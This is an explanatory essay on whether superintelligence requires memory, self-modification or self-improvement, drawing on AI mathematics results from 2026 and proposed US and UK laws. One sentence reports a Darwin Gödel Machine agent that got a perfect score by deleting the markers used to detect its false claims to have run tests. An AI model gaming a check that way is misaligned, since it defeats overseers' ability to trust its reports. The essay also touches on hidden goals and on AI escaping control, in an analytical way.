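The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superhuman AI could consist of many services, each doing a limited task, instead of one persistent agent. To design a bridge, for example, one service might propose shapes, another check the stresses and a third estimate the cost, without any of them needing to remember earlier bridges. Drexler's later essays also treat AI as a resource that people can apply to many tasks.

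Drexler's proposal also includes services that develop other services. To do that well, they would need records of how existing services had performed, which they could use to train better ones. The system as a whole would then have a history, even though each service started every job afresh. The proposal therefore challenges the idea that superhuman ability has to belong to a single lasting agent, but it still involves records and training.

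Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a similar proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system would keep no memory between questions, so asking the same question twice would give the same result.

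This is for safety. An agent needs some lasting state to track its goals, and a hidden goal could persist in that state too. The paper warns that someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question.

The paper argues that this kind of system could do scientific research, and that its approach should still work as computing power becomes superhuman. But the research cycle retains results, even though the inference machine keeps nothing between questions. The system proposes theories and informative experiments, people carry out the experiments, the results go into the dataset, and the cycle starts again.

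In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) answer the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments, gather information and adapt as it goes. They put these activities in separate, inspectable code around the predictor. That code could, for example, search a database and give the predictor the results. New documents would first go through a step that separates "someone claimed this" from "this is true".

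Bengio and colleagues make a claim about where memory and agency should go, but they don't show that the system would outperform every scientist. They leave the design of a full agent for later work. Their safety argument also rules out training the predictor on the consequences of its own answers, which is one way people learn on the job.

### Why Byrnes thinks notes are not enough

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that some kinds of learning require changes to the weights. In *you can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He argues that no system of notes could replace the twenty years it takes a fifteen-year-old to become a world expert, because those years change how the person thinks. He also argues that a group of human geniuses sealed in a data centre for a century would come out with new sciences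 and schools of philosophy. He doubts that language models with frozen weights could do the same, even with a much longer context.

He imagines training a language model on text from which someone has removed all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. The model then gets a linear algebra textbook in its context, along with problems that go beyond the book. Byrnes predicts that it will fail, for these reasons:

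1. The ideas build on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which makes no sense to someone who doesn't know what a matrix is.
2. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. While it works out the next token, each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced.
3. The model's weights contain none of these ideas, so it has to build them up from nothing for each token, within that number of layers.
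4. Writing notes doesn't help, because notes are just more text for the same unchanged weights to read.

A human student has the same trouble at first, but her brain changes as she studies, so a page she couldn't understand in January may be easy in March.

The last step is the most doubtful. One commenter replied that a model can write down what it has worked out, then read it back at the first layer. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, a chain of reasoning could have up to a million steps instead of 100. But each token carries little information from one round to the next. A choice among 50,000 tokens conveys less than 16 bits, while the activations behind it may consist of thousands of numbers.

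Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, so a model that can't follow the textbook can't follow its own notes either. The commenter thought training might teach a model to write explanations that suited it, and to try another when one didn't work.

Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes gives a good reason to think that learning a deep new field from notes would be inefficient, but not that it would be impossible. His argument also applies much less to a single new concept, because a program that already understands insects, bites and illness needs only one more step to form the concept of a carrier. He also cites mathematicians' view that language models haven't produced useful new conceptual frameworks, but that was before the AI proofs of late 2026.

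Byrnes makes a related argument about imitation. Suppose a transformer is trained on a million rounds of another program learning the video game Breakout from scratch, and its weights are then frozen. He expects the transformer to imitate the behavior in its training data but not to keep improving as the other program would, because it would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its activations. He agrees that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this, as the example of AIXI suggests.

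Simple learning can happen without any change to the weights. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Its training covered only 50 steps, but with its weights frozen it kept learning up to the hundredth. This is far simpler than inventing linear algebra. But Byrnes tells readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence, and a machine might surpass people at many things without inventing a field that deep.

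### Learning from a lifetime of experience

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton give another reason to want lasting change. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI trained mainly on human data will run into limits, and that future agents should learn from long streams of their own experience instead of short, separate conversations. This is a good reason to expect experience to be valuable, but it doesn't show that an agent's weights must change while it works, because a developer could save the experience and use it to train a successor.

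Hendrycks and colleagues, whose 2025 definition of AGI includes long-term memory, warn that a long context can hide a model's lack of it. A model may seem to remember a project because the whole project is still in its context. As the project grows, processing it takes more computation, and eventually it no longer fits in the context.

But under a performance definition, a hidden weakness is not a problem if the substitute works on every task. The warning still matters because people may test a model for an afternoon and assume that it could do the same job for a year.

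Updating the weights after every conversation is not a perfectly safe way to store earlier work either, because it can cause catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this as the sudden loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models. A model that learned a company's accounting rules on Monday might be worse at French on Tuesday.

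### A thousand sessions

Suppose a model with frozen weights spends a thousand sessions trying to develop a cheap battery that lasts for 10,000 charges. Laboratory staff carry out its experiments. Each session produces 20,000 words of reasoning and results, and the model's context holds 500,000 words. The full record of 25 sessions would fill the context, so the model writes a 400-word note at the end of each session and reads all the notes so far at the start of the next.

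By the last session, the notes are about 400,000 words long, leaving 100,000 words of context for new work. Over the whole programme, the model reads about 200 million words of notes, ten times the 20 million words it produces. It has to reread the notes because each session starts with the same weights as the first.

The notes work well for preserving recipes, measurements and lists of what has failed. In some ways they are better than a chemist's memory, because they don't fade and ten copies of the model can read them on the same day.

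The model's notes also leave things out. In session 212, the model chooses to bake the electrodes at 80°C because those baked at higher temperatures cracked after 300 charges, but it writes down only "bake at 80°C". In session 640, it raises the temperature to 95°C to halve the baking time, and the electrodes crack after 300 charges.

Stafiniak and Claude relate an observation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When its context filled up, Claude Code replaced the record of its earlier work with a summary. It then undid improvements that had taken a lot of effort, because the summary included the decisions but not the reasons for them.

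Better notes would prevent the mistake with the electrodes. The model could record its reasons, or archive the full record and search it for "temperature" before changing the temperature. Condensing the notes repeatedly would be riskier. If each reason had a 95% chance of surviving each round, only about 36% would survive twenty rounds ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$).

An archive also helps only if the model searches it for the right thing. Suppose the voltage dipped slightly in session 90, and nobody thought it important. In session 900, the dip would explain why the batteries are failing, but nothing prompts the model to search for it. A chemist who had watched every test might remember the dip on seeing a similar curve.

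Stafiniak and Claude distinguish three things that build up over a long collaboration: facts, working habits, and taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Notes preserve facts with little loss, habits with somewhat more, and taste least well. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom they also discuss, replies to Patel that a machine needn't learn as people do to get the same results, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Training alone might give a model better taste than any chemist before the battery project begins. The model could then outperform them all without its taste improving during the project.

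How well the notes work also depends on how unfamiliar the research becomes. The model can easily understand its notes if the battery uses known chemistry. But if the work leads to a new science with many layers of new concepts, Byrnes would expect the model in session 1,000 to struggle with notes it wrote in session 900.

The developer could deal with this by training a new model on the record after session 500. The new model would begin the second half of the project with some information from the first half in its weights, although neither model would change while it was working. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a similar division of labour, in which notes and documentation supply information while real gains in intelligence come with the next generation of models.

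### Does the notebook belong to the system?

The battery researcher has a persistent internal trajectory only if its notes count as part of the system, in which case most of that trajectory is in plain text. It is reasonable either to count the notes or to leave them out, as long as the choice stays the same throughout an argument.

Crediting "the AI" with inventing the battery counts its notes as part of the AI, because the model alone would have started from scratch a thousand times. The AI in that sense has memory. If "the AI" means only the model, without the notes, then it should be judged by what it can do in one session.

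The battery researcher's notes can reasonably be counted as part of the system, because it reads them before every session, acts on them, and would do much worse without them. One objection is that a notebook is just something the model reads, like a library book. Byrnes remarks that owning unread mathematics textbooks doesn't make anyone a mathematician. That is a good reason to exclude notes that the model can't understand or never opens, but not notes that it uses in this way.

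Not everyone who wants a mind to grow without end insists that the record be inside it. Hegelich and colleagues, for example, propose an external shared memory that keeps old frameworks as well as new ones, because a new framework may fail and an old one may become useful again. For that purpose, the record must last and the system must still be able to understand it. A notebook can easily last, but Byrnes's doubts are about whether the system could still understand the record.

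## What have fixed and self-modifying AI systems achieved?

During 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and other systems improved at their tasks by rewriting their own code or weights. These results can be used to test some of the claims about what superintelligence requires. If exceptional work depends on self-modification, the best results should come from systems that modify themselves, and if it depends on self-extension, mathematicians should find new concepts in the proofs. Whether it requires a persistent internal trajectory is harder to test, because laboratories rarely say whether a model's weights changed while it worked.

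### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they do, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI used a model that was still in training. The company gave different versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents, some looking for a proof that fluids always stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

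Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving an easier problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

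The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. Across 10,000 agents, that averages 13 million tokens and 270 messages each. Much of what the group had learned was therefore in text that the agents or Codex could reread.

OpenAI also changed the weights partway through, by switching the agents to a further-trained version of the model. It doesn't say that the agents' work on the problem went into that training, and nothing in its account suggests that they rewrote themselves. So the proof didn't need self-modification, but it is a poor test of whether notes are enough, because the notes and the weights both improved. A better test, which OpenAI hasn't reported, would run the original weights with the Euler solution in the prompts and the newer weights without it.

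The main idea also came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who layered infinitely many well-behaved solutions to produce a flow that breaks down. However, the force needed to drive the combined flow wasn't smooth. The agents made it smooth, which is a great achievement, but they worked within the mathematicians' framework.

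Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on closely related problems with the help of several companies' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was public, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If so, the weights may already have contained traces of the pair's search when the agents began.

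### Two proofs in one day

Two laboratories produced a second result at almost the same time. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the permanent is $ad + bc$, while the better-known determinant is $ad - bc$.

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both add up a product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. The determinant puts a minus sign on half of these products. A table with 20 rows has $20!$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication, which computer scientists write as VP ≠ VNP.

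On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof. Anthropic's shows that for large tables with $n$ rows, the number of operations is at least

$$2^{c(\log_2 n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant $c$. OpenAI's has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. To see why this exceeds every polynomial, write $n^k$ as $2^{k\log_2 n}$. The bound is larger once $\log_2 n$ exceeds $(k/c)^3$. If $c$ were 1, the bound would overtake $n^2$ at 256 rows, but it wouldn't overtake $n^{10}$ until $n$ reached $2^{1000}$.

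The proofs combine old and new methods. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a known tool, Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, to split the problem into two cases. The proof settles one case by diagonalization, constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book" but finds a "highly nontrivial" compression step in both proofs. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques.

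Aaronson and Gur could both be right, because a proof can combine familiar tools in a way that nobody had managed in 47 years. Whether that combination is a new concept is as debatable as whether the fever program's "carrier" was one.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote a 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. Neither company appears to have said whether its model's weights changed during the work. But two separately trained systems found similar proofs within hours of each other, so the result is less likely to have depended on something peculiar to one system's development, although both had presumably learned from much of the same literature.

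### A code that nobody had used

The clearest candidate for a new concept is in a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding a slightly better approximate answer than current methods give is as hard as solving the notoriously hard problems known as NP-hard.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

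A code here is a way to write a message with enough repetition that a checker can detect mistakes after reading only a few symbols. Researchers often use the "long code", which lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message. A three-bit message can take eight values, so there are $2^8$, or 256, such questions, and the long code is 256 bits long. Moshkovitz says the new code has a strange recursive construction and differs from both the long code and a known shorter version of it.

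A new representation that settles a question the old ones hadn't is a good example of epistemic self-extension. But Moshkovitz was giving her first impressions on the evening of the release, and she suspects there may also be a proof using a more natural code, so the model may not have needed the new one. Aaronson also doesn't say how OpenAI ran the model or whether its weights changed, so the new code might have existed only in the model's context and the resulting paper.

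The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. The hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt in the summer in which a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy it, up from 41.6%. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques it used to lead to a full proof.

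In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of his account. The proof is based on an older argument for a simpler version of the problem, but that argument uses a device with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating the device with a long chain of "theta lifts", an existing tool that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of a million terms, the chain would have about a thousand links. Alpöge thought the suggestion would astonish other mathematicians.

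Alpöge also wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and in November he could still remember October's ideas. He had also studied the subject since he was a student, so at least one of the two had an internal state that persisted and developed throughout the work. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether Claude's weights changed over those six weeks. The proof is evidence of how much such a partnership can do, but we can't tell from it what Claude would have done without Alpöge's memory and judgement.

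A stronger test of self-extension may be the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow argues that nobody has a good approach, and he compares using language models on it to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon". A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people also once had no idea how to rule out every possible arrangement of spheres in the Kepler conjecture. If an AI system solves P versus NP, it will be hard to say that the necessary ideas already existed, because experts said beforehand that they didn't.

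### How far an outside record can go

Proof checkers make some long projects easier to continue from notes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

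That is about 440 lines per theorem, but a model needs only a theorem's statement to use it. If each statement takes five lines, the statements take fewer than 150,000 lines in total, or about 1% of the whole. The model can skip the rest because the computer has already checked it. By contrast, the battery researcher's note "bake at 80°C" was dangerous because the model couldn't rely on it without knowing the reason for it.

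So thousands of results can build on one another in files, whether or not the weights change. This is some evidence against the view that deep cumulative work must happen inside the model. It doesn't resolve Byrnes's doubts about learning a new field from notes, because Claude had presumably learned a lot of the relevant mathematics in training.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI models on small interactive games that they can't have studied. The games come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

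The model was the same, so the difference of almost 30 points came from the setup. The rest of the improvement since March came with newer models, for which developers had changed the weights. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI appears to have said whether the weights stayed fixed during the test, but a released model's weights usually do. If they did, the model worked out unfamiliar rules in its context without needing a lasting internal change.

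Each game is short, though, and this kind of learning may not be enough for a job that takes years. People can solve all of these games, so a perfect score shows only that a system can match people on them.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

The best-known self-modifying systems are much less impressive than the provers. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple coding agent and kept an archive of its descendants. In each round, their program chose an agent from the archive, favouring those that scored well and had few children. That agent used records of its failures to rewrite its own code, producing a child. If the child could still edit programs, it joined the archive. Over 80 rounds, these rewrites added better editing tools and had the agents make several attempts at a problem before choosing one.

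In another version, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents never did the rewriting. This version did worse than the full system. That is modest evidence of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, because getting better at coding made the agents better at improving agents.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, changes other programs rather than its own code. Language models propose edits to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs go into a database that supplies examples for later prompts. Its discoveries include a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49.

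A third approach changes the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage and write study notes, such as a list of the passage's implications. They then trained the model on the notes and asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. They rewarded the model for writing notes that led to better answers.

| System | What changed | What people kept fixed | Result |
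|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code and tools | Model weights, tests, rules for choosing parents | From 20.0% to 50.0% on real software repairs; from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second coding test |
| AlphaEvolve | Candidate programs and the examples in prompts | Model weights and tests | Beat the best known answer on about a fifth of more than 50 mathematical problems |
| Self-adapting language model | Weights | Passages, questions and training procedure | 47.0% of questions right, against 33.5% after training on the passages alone |

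The self-adapting model comes closest to having a persistent internal trajectory. One drawback is that as it learned more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

When developers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the false reports.

These systems were also soon surpassed by ordinary progress in AI models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 80.9% of the problems in the full test set, compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% on a subset. The comparison is rough, since the machine also used an older model, but it suggests that a better model, trained by its developers in the usual way, improved results more than the machine's 80 rounds of self-modification did.

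Newer designs change more of the process. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses evaluators that change, and GENOME, which Zhang and colleagues describe, evolves small additions to a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current self-improvement consistently levels off, and that no deployed system has convincingly achieved recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiment shows that an improver can get somewhat better, but 80 rounds are too few to show that it would keep getting better.

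### AI research by AI

Self-improvement through successors is a more serious possibility, because AI systems already help build other AI systems. AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so this is a weak feedback loop. If ten generations each saved another 1%, training would take about 10% less time than at the start.

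Choosing which experiments to run may matter more. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. At that ratio, a result that took the best expert 230 hours on a chip would take Opus 5.5 about 100.

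The models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is roughly a tenfold increase over ten months, which implies the best model at the start was about a quarter as efficient as the best expert. These gains were between successive models, so the test doesn't show a model improving itself. It also doesn't show how much earlier models contributed to later ones. Measuring that would require comparing successors, as was done for MetaRSI-v1.

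AI can also make other systems faster without making them more intelligent. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal model sped up more than 30 biology models about fourfold on average in under four weeks. An earlier version of Claude had sped up seven such models by up to 2.5 times. Similar work on a laboratory's own software would make research cheaper.

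AI laboratories rarely report how much of their own research AI does, and their reports soon go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. That October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company did not yet have self-improving AI but had AI that "improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (*Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Scientific American). Models have become much more capable since then.

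This makes the mathematical results harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents didn't redesign themselves while they worked on Navier–Stokes, but earlier AI systems may have written much of the code used to train their model. On Ord's loose definition, recursive self-improvement probably contributed to the proof. Whether it did on a strict definition depends on how much AI sped up OpenAI's research. OpenAI hasn't said how much it did.

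Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including making better AI. TasteVal supports part of this, since AI research has tests and models are improving at it quickly. But a computer can check a proof much faster than a laboratory can train a large model and find out whether it is better overall. Success in mathematics may therefore carry over to speeding up code sooner than to choosing the best design for the next model.

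### Better at proving than at explaining

Some mathematicians now regard AI as superhuman in their field. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) refers to "newly superhuman AI mathematicians". In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

But mathematicians also explain things to one another, and AI systems seem much worse at that. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also describes Terence Tao's view that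 mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for making proofs understandable.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight, so a file nobody understands isn't a proof. This is a dispute about the word "proof", and the Riemann hypothesis is true under either definition. But they are right that explaining a theorem is part of mathematics. By the standard of Hughes and colleagues, the Lean file is certainly novel to human observers, but people can't yet learn much from it.

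A performance definition of superintelligence covers every intellectual task, including explanation. A system that proves theorems no person could prove, but writes up the proofs worse than an average mathematician, hasn't surpassed people in every part of mathematics. It may be further behind in fields where results are harder to check, such as diplomacy.

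## What difference does the definition make to law and to judgements of danger?

Mathematicians can call an AI system superhuman at proofs without deciding whether it is superintelligent, but if a law bans superintelligence, someone has to decide this to determine whether a particular machine is legal. Two bills in the US Congress define superintelligence. One includes potential self-modification in the definition, while the other leaves it out but bans it separately.

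### "Potentially" able to modify itself

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, towards broad objectives.
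- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can let a program "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve how it works "independently", in ways that might allow it to escape human control.

This looks like a process definition because all three conditions are necessary, but the condition on self-modification is very weak. A potential capacity is enough, so the software doesn't have to modify itself or even clearly be able to. The change also doesn't have to be an improvement or lead to another change.

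The finished machine, which outperforms every expert and has fixed weights, would almost certainly meet this definition. In an afternoon, an engineer could give it access to its own harness files, and it could then change how it worked. Its developer might argue that it can't do anything "independently" because it only answers questions on a sealed server. That argument would work only if the seal were hard to remove, since the definition includes AI that someone could easily modify.

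The growing machine, which starts out about as able as a good undergraduate and keeps extending itself, is a harder case. The bill doesn't specify whether "human cognitive performance" means that of an average adult or a leading expert. A good undergraduate does better than the average adult at most academic tasks, so the machine might count as superintelligent from the start on the lower standard. On the higher standard it wouldn't, unless "can easily be modified" includes modifying itself. If the machine would reach expert level after three years without any human effort, a court would have to decide whether that counts as "easily".

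However, the bill's duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, whether or not it meets this definition. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused, or deployed a system without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The definition affects only what the programme studies, such as whether existing systems could reach superintelligence and whether the government should nationalise its development.

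A threshold based on training compute also misses some self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting its own code without changing its model's weights, so it added nothing to the model's training compute. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

### A ban on superintelligence and on its precursors

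Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill is meant to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither criterion mentions self-improvement.

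The sponsors published that summary three weeks before they introduced the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The difference could decide a case. Suppose a system beats people at 20 tasks out of 100, equals them at 40 and does worse at 40. It would meet the summary's definition because it matches or exceeds people at 60 tasks, which is a broad range, but it would not meet the definition Stan describes because it beats them at only 20.

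The other definition, based on the ability to disempower humanity, resembles one in a British bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or subvert "relevant human authorities". A system that was extremely good at hacking and poor at everything else could meet this definition, while one that was brilliant at mathematics but unable to deceive officials would fall outside it.

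Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the American bill brings self-modification back as a "precursor" trait, along with deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six listed traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). This is stricter than Stan suggests by calling self-modification a warning sign to watch for.

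| Rule | Finished machine | Growing machine in its first year |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal definition | Almost certainly meets it | Meets it only if "human" means an average adult, or if improving itself counts as easy modification |
| Hawley–Blumenthal duties | Apply if training took over $10^{26}$ operations | The same |
| Sanders–Casar definition, as introduced | Meets it | Meets it only if "human" means an average adult |
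| Sanders–Casar precursor traits | Has at least one, because it can automate AI research | Has at least one, because it can modify its own functions |
| British definition | Meets it if it could defeat the authorities | Probably doesn't meet it yet |

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban both machines, but for different reasons. It defines superintelligence by performance or power, and treats self-modification as a sign or cause of superintelligence rather than part of its definition. That is a sensible way to organise the concepts, but it makes the list of precursors very important. The bill defines a precursor as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and many things could, including faster chips.

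Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw existing AI. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The criminal penalties, which Stan reports could reach 20 years in prison, also apply to reckless violations. On a literal reading, a programmer who carelessly let a coding agent edit its own harness might be at risk of prosecution.

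The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop present work at the frontier. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set rules. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines such development using a threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations. But the ban on precursors would continue even after the pause ended. Roll Call reports that Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. To keep useful coding agents legal, the bill would need to specify a narrower trait than a system's ability to modify its own functions.

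### Limit the level or limit the loop?

Some proposals from late 2026 would limit how capable AI becomes, and others would limit how AI helps build more capable AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

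Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to the tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

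Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects a limit based on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. This training can improve a model's mathematics without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article, so a laboratory near the limit would have a reason to use more of it.

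Perplexity also measures the model rather than the whole agent. A limit on perplexity wouldn't reflect the gains GPT-6.2 Astra made on ARC-AGI-3 from an adapted setup, or the difference between one agent and ten thousand that share their results. Performance on a large set of tasks would be a better measure, though the laboratories would have to agree on the tasks and keep them secret.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes limiting recursive self-improvement, partly by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Suppose a laboratory could otherwise produce a new generation every 30 days, each twice as capable as the last. In 360 days, it would produce twelve generations and a 4,096-fold gain in capability. Adding a 90-day wait to each generation would reduce this to three generations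 and an eightfold gain.

The wait would also prevent the runaway case in which generations become ever shorter, because none could take less than 60 days. But it wouldn't limit how capable the models eventually became. In the example, the laboratory would still achieve the 4,096-fold gain after about four years. It might also avoid the wait by taking smaller steps. If "much stronger" meant 50% more capable, two steps of 40% would almost double a model's capability without triggering the rule.

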